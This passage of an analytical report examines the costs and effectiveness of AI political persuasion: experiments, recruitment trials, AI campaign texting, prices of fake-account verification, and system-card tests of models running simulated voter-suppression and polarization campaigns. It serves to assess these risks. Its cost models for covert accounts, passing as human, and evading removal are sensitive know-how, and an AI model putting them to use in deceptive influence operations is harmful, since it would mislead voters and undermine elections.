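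A fake account that answers a stranger within a second, in 300 words full of statistics, is unlikely to pass for an ordinary person. A covert campaign therefore has to accept roughly these limits on speed and length, and give up around 30% of the effect. If the number of people who change their minds falls in proportion, each changed mind costs over 40% more than it would with an openly labelled chatbot with no length limit. The remaining advantage over human staff is price. The operator gets the persuasive skill of a coached debating champion for a few cents, and waiting 92 seconds adds no cost because the model can answer other people in the meantime.

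Keeping messages short may not be enough to hide that an AI is writing them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and about three-quarters of its opponents still recognized it as an AI. This is weak evidence about how well newer models pass as human, because GPT-4 is an old model and participants were asked to guess only after the debate. People who thought they were debating an AI moved further toward its position, but Salvi and colleagues warn that the cause could run either way, since people may have taken a good argument as a sign of AI.

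Hiding the purpose of a conversation can also make it less persuasive. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots tried to steer people toward sponsored products. When participants were warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose a sponsored product. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% did. A model apparently sells less when it must hide that it is selling, and a fake account that must hide that it is campaigning could likewise persuade less.

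### What personal data adds

Much of the concern about AI persuasion has centred on messages tailored to each individual. Salvi and colleagues reported what looked like a large benefit from tailoring. Their 900 participants each debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on a side chosen at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these data raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side by 81%, compared with a human opponent without the data.

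That figure combines two differences, because GPT-4 replaced the human and also had the data. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 22% and could have been due to chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalization, and the odds were 49% higher with the data (interval −3% to +128%). The original article called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error. The corrected probability of seeing so large a difference by chance is 7%, up from 4%.

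Larger experiments found that personalization had a much smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that it added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried giving the model the person's own explanation of their view, training it on personalized conversations, and using personal data to select the best reply. No method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In Poland, Lin and colleagues saw no significant change in vote choice when their chatbots stopped personalizing, though one candidate's supporters became less likely to say they would vote.

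These results conflict less than they seem to. Only about 150 people debated GPT-4 in each of its two conditions, so the confidence interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit from personal data. The debate format may also have favoured personal data. A model limited to a sentence or two can't win by piling up facts, so choosing the right argument matters more. In an open-ended conversation, people reveal what they care about as they write. A chatbot without a profile responds to that, so the "non-personalized" condition already includes a good deal of tailoring.

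Some studies of single messages look more favourable to personalization, perhaps because the sender has no replies to learn from. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to readers' personality traits or moral values, in marketing, politics and health. But in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested donation appeals, personalized messages did better than generic ones in only one of two studies. In both, messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An operator using guessed or outdated profiles could therefore lose as much from mismatched messages as it gains from well-matched ones.

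Personalization adds 0.43 points to a conversation's average effect of 9.4 points, an increase of less than 5%. For a campaign that spends $4.00 per person, a profile of each person is worth buying only if it costs less than about 18 cents.

Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach. In the 2025 experiments, conversations moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Some of that difference arises because people who already agree can't move much further. Still, an operator who could identify opponents in advance would gain far more from doing so than from tailoring the messages.

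### Fading effects and repeated conversations

Attitudes drift back after a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues similarly found that a third remained, and Chen and colleagues measured 38% after five weeks for attitudes on college tuition.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

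Cost therefore depends heavily on timing. In the invented campaign, 40% of the effect lasted until the election and a changed mind cost $200. If only 14% lasts, the cost rises to about $570. If the campaign holds all its conversations the day before the election and nothing fades, the cost is $80. Human staff would struggle to do this, because 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes would take 58 people a 40-hour week. An AI system can hold them all in one day, if the campaign can find 10,000 people willing to talk that day.

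The campaign could instead talk to the same people again. Suppose a second conversation costs $2.00, because the campaign doesn't have to recruit anyone, and fully restores the original effect just before the election. The campaign then spends $6.00 per person, or $120 per changed mind, which is cheaper than a single early conversation but more expensive than a single late one. Repetition makes more sense if each conversation adds to the effect of the last, but the experiments with several sessions don't establish whether it does.

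*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, who discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model every time. After each session, participants reported how much their opinion had changed. There was no control group without a chatbot, and the chatbots were instructed to point out fallacies, not to defend a fixed position. The data can therefore show how self-reported opinion change developed over the weeks, but not how much persuasion a campaign would gain from a fourth conversation. They also suggest that it is hard to keep people coming back, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions.

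Participants are easier to retain when a study is set up for daily use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Some discussed UK policy and others discussed personal matters. The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner, from cold and formal to eager for friendship.

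Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Over the month, people became sadder at the thought of losing the chatbot, especially a friendly one. Letting the model remember earlier conversations didn't make it more engaging, likeable or helpful. They were studying attachment, which might keep someone talking without changing their politics. Similarly, in the earlier experiments that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews, a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity.

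There is weak evidence that people agree with an AI more often with practice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), participants agreed with the AI in 20.9% of cases at the start and 28.5% four weeks later. The AI was helping them recognize misinformation, so they had good reason to agree with it. It is unknown whether agreement would rise as much with a chatbot built to promote a political agenda.

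### From opinions to actions

Experiments on opinion may be a poor guide to campaigns that want people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant opened another website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

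The chatbots that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and weak in the second. The fact-heavy instructions were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

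An operator who wants signatures, donations or turnout would therefore do better to look for sympathizers, who may also be easier to engage. Keeping messages short might hurt such a campaign less than one meant to change opinions, because including many facts seems to matter less for prompting action. This is a guess, since the experiment that restricted the AI's messages measured only opinions. Signing a petition is also a small commitment, and someone who signs during a paid survey may not go out to vote.

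### Paid attention and absent opponents

Every experiment on political opinion described here recruited people who had agreed to take part in a study, and most of them were paid. They read the chatbot's messages because the task required it. It would be hard to get someone scrolling through a phone to spend the 14 minutes that each participant spent in the expert experiments. The real-world discount is meant to account for this difference, and only trials outside paid surveys can measure it.

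Participants might also falsely report changing their minds, to please the researchers or to finish sooner. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that this would be unlikely to produce effects lasting for months. The petition results also count against this explanation, since anyone could skip the signing page. Neither argument rules out some exaggeration in ratings given straight after a conversation.

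In a real campaign, people also hear from the other side. Lin and colleagues' participants talked to a chatbot for only one candidate, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if both sides used one. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), a handicap that an open campaign would share but a covert one would avoid.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one-sided information. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling them which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

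In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that telling participants the model was biased against their party reduced its ability to correct their misconceptions about economic policy by 28%. In the cost formula, halving the effect is equivalent to doubling the campaign's total spending. A covert account avoids such a warning as long as nobody identifies it, but to stay hidden it has to write shorter messages and send them more slowly.

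## What it costs to get people talking, from recruitment trials

Most participants in persuasion experiments talk to a chatbot because they are paid to. A campaign has to find people to talk to its chatbot, and Chen and colleagues measured what that costs. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people to compare chatbots with the videos that campaigns already use, then tried three ways of starting conversations. Recruitment accounted for nearly all of the cost. Their main result, that chatbots can persuade voters more cheaply than advertising, comes from discounting the effect of advertising for real-world conditions but not the effect of the chatbot.

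### Chatbots and campaign videos

In the first experiment, in December 2024, some of the 5,150 participants talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Others watched a three-minute video that had worked well in earlier research, in which a teacher made the same case. The conversation and the video were about equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later.

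The chatbot posed as Nicole, a schoolteacher from El Paso, in about half of the conversations and introduced itself as an AI in the rest. The disguise made no measurable difference, so inventing a person may not make an operator's chatbot more persuasive.

The second experiment, in March 2025, used a newer Claude model, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and three issues. The chatbot raised support for its side by 20.3 percentage points on tuition, 12.5 on the minimum wage and 6.0 on transgender people's use of restrooms. The advertisements raised it by 19.1, 9.7 and 9.8 points, respectively. The average effects across the three issues differed by a tenth of a point.

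Later models have persuaded people more than the videos did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On tuition, the four models available in August 2025 moved opinion by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the video's figure is an adjusted estimate from the earlier research. They measured opinion straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the difference lasts.

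For their cost estimates, Chen and colleagues assumed that both the chatbot and the video had a lasting effect of 5 points. In their appendix, they report a larger effect for the chatbot on the tuition question, 15.5 points at first and 6.9 after five weeks. Using 6.9 points would reduce the chatbot's costs per vote, given below, by a little over a quarter.

### Three ways of finding listeners

In February 2025, Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people, or one for every 264 accounts, wrote anything to the chatbot. Advertising cost $3.63 per conversation, though with so few conversations, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about $2.80 and $4.80. Inference added about $0.05, or 1.4% of the $3.68 total. Dividing that total by a lasting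 effect of 5 percentage points gives $74 per changed mind, which the researchers call a vote.

In March the advertisement offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, and 248 of them took the survey containing it. Of those, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once, 73 wrote at least twice, and 59% never wrote. The payment roughly tripled the share of viewers who talked, from 0.4% to 1.2%. But 168 people left an email address to collect their dollar, so at least 66 of them had never written to the chatbot.

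The advertisements cost $96.35 and the payments $168. Including inference, that is $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per vote. The cost per conversation is lower than with advertising alone only because a single message counts as a conversation. If we count only the 73 people who wrote twice, it is $3.67, almost the same as without the payment.

Someone who sends one message and leaves also sees little persuasive text, only a greeting and one short reply. In the experiments, the median participant wrote four messages, and the chatbot's instructions limited each reply to 60 words. The estimate still applies the full effect of that longer conversation to people who write only once.

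The cheapest conversations came from Prolific's paid panel, where Chen and colleagues put the cost at $2.39, including the participant's payment, the website's fees and inference.

| | Advertisement only | Advertisement plus $1 | Paid panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the invitation | 14,523 | 8,253 | – |
| People who wrote at least once | 55 | 102 | – |
| Cost per conversation | $3.68 | $2.64 | $2.39 |
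| Cost per vote, with no real-world discount | $74 | $53 | $48 |

The supply of cheap conversations is small. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States. On the same assumptions, talking to all of them would cost about $263,000 and change 5,500 minds. An average congressional district has only about 250 of these users, enough to gain 13 votes.

Meta's audience is far larger, but few people respond. If 130 million American adults saw the paid advertisement and responded as the 8,253 did, about 1.1 million would write at least twice. The campaign would gain about 57,000 votes and cost about $4.2 million at the trial's prices. Chen and colleagues note that the real number could be lower, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. An unknown front organization would probably do even worse.

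### The comparison with video advertising

The headline compares $48 to $74 per vote for the chatbot with $100 for an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Campaign practitioners told Chen and colleagues that such advertisements had recently cost about $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. The researchers took the video's lasting effect of 5 points and assumed that 1% of it would survive outside an experiment, the lowest estimate from their 12 experts. At that rate, the advertisement changes one mind per 2,000 views, which cost $100.

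The researchers chose a low figure because field experiments on campaigning often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate how persuasive a message will be. Both reasons also apply to chatbots, yet the researchers assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect.

The table shows what happens when the same real-world discount applies to both.

| Share of the effect that survives | Video advertisement, per vote | Chatbot recruited by unpaid advertisement, per vote |
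|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | $1.67 | $123 |
| 14% (median) | $7 | $526 |
| 1% (lowest) | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison sets the $100 in the bottom row against the $74 in the top row. Within any one row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the advertisement, because a conversation costs $3.68 and a view costs five cents. The other two ways of recruiting don't change the picture much. At the median discount, a vote would cost $377 with the $1 payment and $341 on the paid panel. In general, the chatbot is cheaper only if

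> (chatbot's effect × share that survives) / (advertisement's effect × share that survives) > $3.68 / $0.05 ≈ 74

If the chatbot and the advertisement have equal effects in the experiment and the advertisement keeps 1% of its effect, the chatbot has to keep at least 74% of its own to be as cost-effective. If the advertisement keeps 14%, the chatbot is less cost-effective even if it keeps its full effect.

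The discount for the chatbot should arguably be smaller, because someone who answers an advertisement has chosen to talk and must read the messages to reply, whereas an unskippable video plays to people who are waiting for something else. The experts' 14% estimate also covered only video.

The people Chen and colleagues recruited on Meta seemed less persuadable or less engaged than the paid participants. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the chatbot seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. If the chatbot keeps half of its effect and the advertisement keeps 14%, a vote costs $147 with the chatbot and $7 with the advertisement. If newer models have 1.5 to 2.3 times the effect of a video, as in the 2026 experiments, the chatbot's cost per vote falls to $64 to $98.

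The estimate of $7 per mind changed seems too low. At that price, $10 million of advertising would change 1.4 million minds, and elections would be much easier to win. The advertisement's real cost per mind changed may well be nearer to $100. If so, experimental effects shrink enormously outside the laboratory, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that a chatbot's effect doesn't shrink at all.

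The trials therefore give no good reason to think that chatbots are cheaper than video when their users are recruited through advertisements. They give better evidence on the cost of a conversation, which was between $2.39 and $3.68, almost all of it for recruitment. If the effects were equal and discounted equally, a conversation would have to cost five cents in total to match the advertisement. Inference alone cost that much in the trial. Inference has since become cheaper, but recruitment would still have to be almost free.

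### Human contact as a baseline

Joshua Kalla, who later worked on the chatbot trials, studied human campaigning with David Broockman. Their paper *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) analysed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of how much contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. If the effect is zero, campaigns can't buy votes this way at any price, so even a cost of $100 per vote is optimistic.

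This baseline applies to candidates in general elections, when most voters already have a party to guide them. An AI campaign for a presidential candidate is therefore likely to achieve much less than one about an unfamiliar policy. A text conversation that people can abandon at any moment is also unlikely to do much better than a visitor at the door. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that other field experiments found that personal contact is good at getting people to vote and that deep canvassing can lastingly change entrenched attitudes.

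Human conversations are also expensive. The professional canvassers who competed against AI earned about £33 per conversation, and the researchers had already found people for them to talk to. In the field, finding people is much of the work. Before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, the state's Working Families Party held 25,605 one-to-one conversations by phone and in person, according to the party's *WFP Memo* (2025). It made 661,330 attempts to contact voters, or about 26 for every conversation. That total seems to include postcards, so calls and visits alone probably took fewer attempts per conversation.

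### Replies to AI text messages in 2026

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, the group told Wisconsin Public Radio (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). That reply rate, about 0.9%, is low, though it is more than twice the share of people who wrote to the chatbot after seeing the unpaid Meta advertisement. Some of those who replied may only have asked the group to stop.

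At 3.3 cents per text, a texting campaign with this reply rate would pay as much to start a conversation as the unpaid Meta trial did. Below that price, texting would be cheaper. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from the number of replies whether the assistant won her any votes.

Other campaigns adopted the method before the November midterms. A Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the recipient answers. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 of the 100 it wanted for 2026.

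By late October a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI texting, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Most reported uses are answering questions and recording what voters care about, but some campaigns also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used AI texting in his campaign as a Democratic candidate in West Virginia.

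Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if each person received five to ten texts. The lower rate is the useful one for estimating recruitment cost because campaigns pay for texts.

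Santalucia said that between a tenth and a fifth of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts, and that some talk to the AI for hours. At those rates, the company's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations would include 2,000 to 6,000 long ones. If a campaign needs a long exchange to persuade anyone, each one would cost five to ten times as much in recruitment as a single reply.

### What people think of AI outreach

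People might be less willing to talk to a campaign that uses AI than to one that sends a human. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to contact people, and rated the idea on seven-point scales. Depending on the group, the campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform people or to persuade them.

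| Effect of using AI instead of a human | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Sense of a threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |

The two effects on willingness are indistinguishable from zero, although people disliked AI outreach in every other respect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that interest was already too low to fall much further. Average willingness was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom, both below the midpoint of 4, because few people wanted to hear from the other side at all. The answers also concern a hypothetical invitation, and a real one is easier to ignore.

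Averages may hide opposite reactions. British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the AI than others did, perhaps because it spares them an awkward encounter. Americans who saw AI as risky were less willing to talk to it. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the founder of a texting company, who has a product to sell, gave anecdotal evidence of a similar split. Some recipients are reluctant to talk to an AI, while others have longer conversations when they know they are talking to one.

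Using AI therefore doesn't seem to raise the price of a first conversation. The harm comes later, when people avoid the next campaign that contacts them or think worse of the organization responsible. This matters to a political party, but may not matter to a foreign operator using a disposable front organization. A covert account avoids the harm as long as people think it's human.

The damage could also spread to other campaigns. Jessica Alter, co-founder of a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubted that AI should be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". If AI makes it cheap for every campaign to start conversations, people may answer fewer of them, which would raise the cost of recruitment even as inference gets cheaper.

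### Whether attention is the limit

Sceptics of AI persuasion argue that campaigns have always had enough text but too few people willing to read it, and that language models don't give voters more time. Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a person has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most research on AI persuasion measures only whether people accept the message. The trials support the sceptics for any campaign that has to advertise for listeners, because free inference would have saved only five cents per conversation.

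Millions of people already talk to chatbots without any campaign inviting them. In a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. Some users ask about elections, and chatbots have recommended candidates to them. These conversations have no recruitment cost because the voter starts them.

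An outside operator doesn't control the chatbot. A campaign can't, for example, instruct ChatGPT to argue for its candidate with everyone who asks. It can publish material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, and campaigns have begun to do so. Jordan Haines, the chief technology officer of Run for Something, an organization that encourages liberal-leaning candidates, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. But influencing a few facts in an answer is very different from running the kind of conversation that moved opinion in the experiments.

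The argument is much stronger for anyone who controls the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious actors could use a system for mass persuasion if they gained control of one that people rely on for political advice. These actors would already have an audience, so the sceptics' objection would no longer apply. They would instead have to pay to build or take over a popular chatbot, which few operators could afford.

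A covert campaign can avoid recruitment costs by replying to people who are already arguing online. The AI accounts in the Reddit experiment did this, but they used a forum whose members ask others to change their minds, which is an unusually favourable setting. Elsewhere, people can ignore a stranger's reply as easily as an advertisement, so attention is still hard to get even when the campaign doesn't pay for it.

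Accounts and staff also cost money. Assuming for illustration that one reply in 50 leads to a conversation, replies would be a cheaper way to find someone to talk to than Meta advertisements only if accounts and staff cost less than about seven cents per reply.

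## What fake accounts and staff cost, from market prices and simulated campaigns

Verifying a new account usually costs less than a dollar, so the price of accounts rarely limits a covert campaign. The larger expenses are probably making each account credible and losing its conversations when a platform removes it. Until recently, making accounts credible required staff. In September 2026, an Anthropic model scored close to the maximum on a test of running an entire influence operation, but the platforms and users were simulated.

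### Prices by country and platform

To open an account on most platforms, a user has to enter a code that the platform texts to their phone number. The code is supposed to confirm that a person is signing up. Companies with thousands of SIM cards let scammers and political operators use their numbers to receive these codes for a fee.

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index (COTSI) tracks what these companies charge. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published with the index's launch in December 2025, explains how researchers built it. They identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index combines public data from four of these at a time, with the others in reserve. It covers more than 500 platforms in every country and records the number of verifications for sale and their price.

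The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The figure for Meta is separate from those for Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta also owns.

| Country | Average across platforms | Platform | Average across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
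| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

Press coverage focused on the low end of the price range. Min (2025) reported verifications for as little as 8 cents, and Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's two leaders, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. In 2024, researchers discovered a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Verifying all of them at ten cents each would cost $114.

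A verification costs about 62 times as much in Japan as in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Elsewhere, a seller can spread the cost of one card across hundreds of platforms. According to Anton Dek, the study's other leader, sellers recover that cost on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram and profit from the other platforms.

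Whether an operator can use accounts from a cheaper country depends on the platform. Roozenbeek gives the example of a Facebook account that posts about American elections but was registered in Russia, which most users wouldn't notice. The operator can buy such accounts wherever they are cheapest, so strict SIM rules in the target country offer little protection. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number that reveals its country, so an operator who wants to pass as a local has to buy a local number. Someone targeting Japanese voters might therefore pay a few cents per account on Facebook but the Japanese price on WhatsApp.

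Prices before elections fit this explanation. The researchers looked at eight large platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. The price of a Telegram account rose by an average of 12% and that of a WhatsApp account by 15%, but they found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations are the likely reason for the increases. Scammers might also want local numbers at election time, and the price data can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of buyer. At global average prices, the increases come to only about 11 cents on Telegram and 15 cents on WhatsApp. That wouldn't deter a buyer, though it might alert a defender.

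Laws against this trade have displaced it more than stopped it. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of other people, sellers had suspended Russian numbers by September 2025, but companies operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The UK passed a law in April 2025 against SIM farms, the large banks of SIM cards that supply the trade. It was not yet in force when the researchers published their findings, so the ten-cent British price can't be used to judge whether the law works.

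### The cost of an account that lasts

A verification is only enough to open an account, which the platform can still block later. So far COTSI tracks only the price and supply of verifications, not how long accounts last.

Some purchases fail immediately. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, the average price of $0.26 for an American account rises to $1.24 per working account with the first seller and at most $0.29 with the second.

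An account with no history is also poorly suited to campaigning, so someone has to give it a plausible past and keep it active. Campaigns can buy signs of popularity as well. A 2022 study that Dek co-wrote found that about ten euros could buy 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. Purchased views may make an account look established, but they don't get a real person to reply to it.

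For a conversational campaign, the useful unit is the cost per person engaged, meaning someone who actually exchanges messages with the account:

> account cost per person engaged = (verification price / share that succeed + cost of preparing and keeping the account) / people engaged before removal

The first three price columns below are based on COTSI's averages, on the assumption that every verification succeeds and preparation is free. The last column adds an invented $5 for preparing an X account, enough for half an hour of work at $10 an hour.

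| People engaged per account | X ($0.10) | WhatsApp ($1.02) | Average Japanese account ($4.93) | X plus $5 of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.00 | $10.20 | $49.30 | $51.00 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $1.02 | $4.93 | $5.10 |
| 10 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.49 | $0.51 |
| 100 | $0.001 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

In the top row, the platform removes ten accounts for every person who starts talking. The invented campaign in the first section allowed $0.50 per person for accounts. Unprepared X accounts would stay within that budget if as few as one in five engaged anyone. Each WhatsApp account would have to engage at least two people, and each prepared X account about ten.

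In the earlier illustration, replies break even with advertising on Meta at about seven cents each. At that price, an unprepared X account becomes cheaper than the ads after two replies and a prepared one after about 70, not counting the cost of writing the replies. The number of replies an account can post before removal therefore matters much more than whether the account cost eight cents or eleven.

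Doubling the price of verification would raise the cost of the prepared X account by only 2%. Removing accounts twice as quickly would double the cost per person engaged. Identity checks could have a larger effect than a price increase if they made some accounts impossible to buy.

Removing an account also interrupts all of its conversations. Suppose an account is talking to 50 people and the operator spent $2.00 to recruit each one, as in the invented campaign. Losing the account wastes up to $100 of recruitment spending, a thousand times the price of verifying a replacement on X. The loss is smaller if the conversations were nearly over or some people are willing to resume with a new account. It is worst for relationships meant to last for weeks, because a stranger can't easily take them over.

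### Staff budgets before generative AI

The February 2018 US indictment of the Internet Research Agency put the monthly budget of Project Lakhta, the wider influence operation that included the agency's work, at more than 73 million rubles (over $1.25 million) in September 2016. By July 2016, more than 80 employees were working on the part aimed at Americans. The budget also paid for work aimed at Russians and at other countries, so dividing it by 80 would greatly overstate what each of those employees cost.

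Accounts would be a small part of such a budget. At the recent price of ten cents each, verifying 10,000 accounts on X would cost $1,000, less than a thousandth of one month's budget.

The cost of human labour also explains why operations of that period mostly published posts instead of starting conversations. Musser estimated that a human-written propaganda post cost $0.44. At that rate, if one reply in 50 starts a conversation, finding one willing person would cost $22, about six times as much as finding one through advertising on Meta. The same 50 replies would cost between $0.03 and $1.20 if a machine wrote them, based on Musser's figures.

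But even if a model replaces the writers, someone still has to plan the campaign, decide what each persona posts and where, keep the personas consistent with one another, and replace accounts that disappear. The saving from automation depends on how much of this other work a model can do.

### Testing a model as campaign manager

Anthropic began testing this in 2026 and publishes the results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced the first version of the test. The model receives tools for acting on simulated social media platforms, where it faces moderation and active opponents. In one scenario, a user asks it to fake grassroots activity that discourages people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, the user asks it to find divisions within a country's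 population and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group.

To measure what the model can do, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version that was trained less to refuse harmful requests. In April, each scenario had 70 criteria, and the score was the average share that the model met.

Anthropic rebuilt the test for its Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (July 2026). The model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could create accounts. It could read replies to its posts, and the operator sometimes changed the campaign's objective halfway through. Simulated platforms banned accounts and limited how often the model could act. The three difficulty levels differed in the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign, which lasted several weeks of simulated time. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level and reported the median score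 out of 32 at the hardest level.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, used the July method again. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The table shows the scores of the helpful-only versions.

| Model | Card | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | April | 59.5% | 42.1% |
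| Opus 4.8 | July | 21.0 of 32 | 24.0 of 32 |
| Mythos 5 | July | 24.0 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 |
| Opus 5 | July | 23.5 of 32 | 26.0 of 32 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 29.5 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The April percentages aren't comparable with the later scores because both the tasks and the scoring changed. Mythos 5.1 is directly comparable with Mythos 5, and scored 5.5 points higher in the first scenario and 5.0 points higher in the second. It came within 3.5 points of a perfect score in both.

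Anthropic's description of what still needed people changed along with the scores. In April it judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and couldn't yet effectively manage a network of personas, coordinate content delivery, or deceive individuals at scale. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks without safeguards. Mythos Preview averaged 50.8% across the two scenarios.

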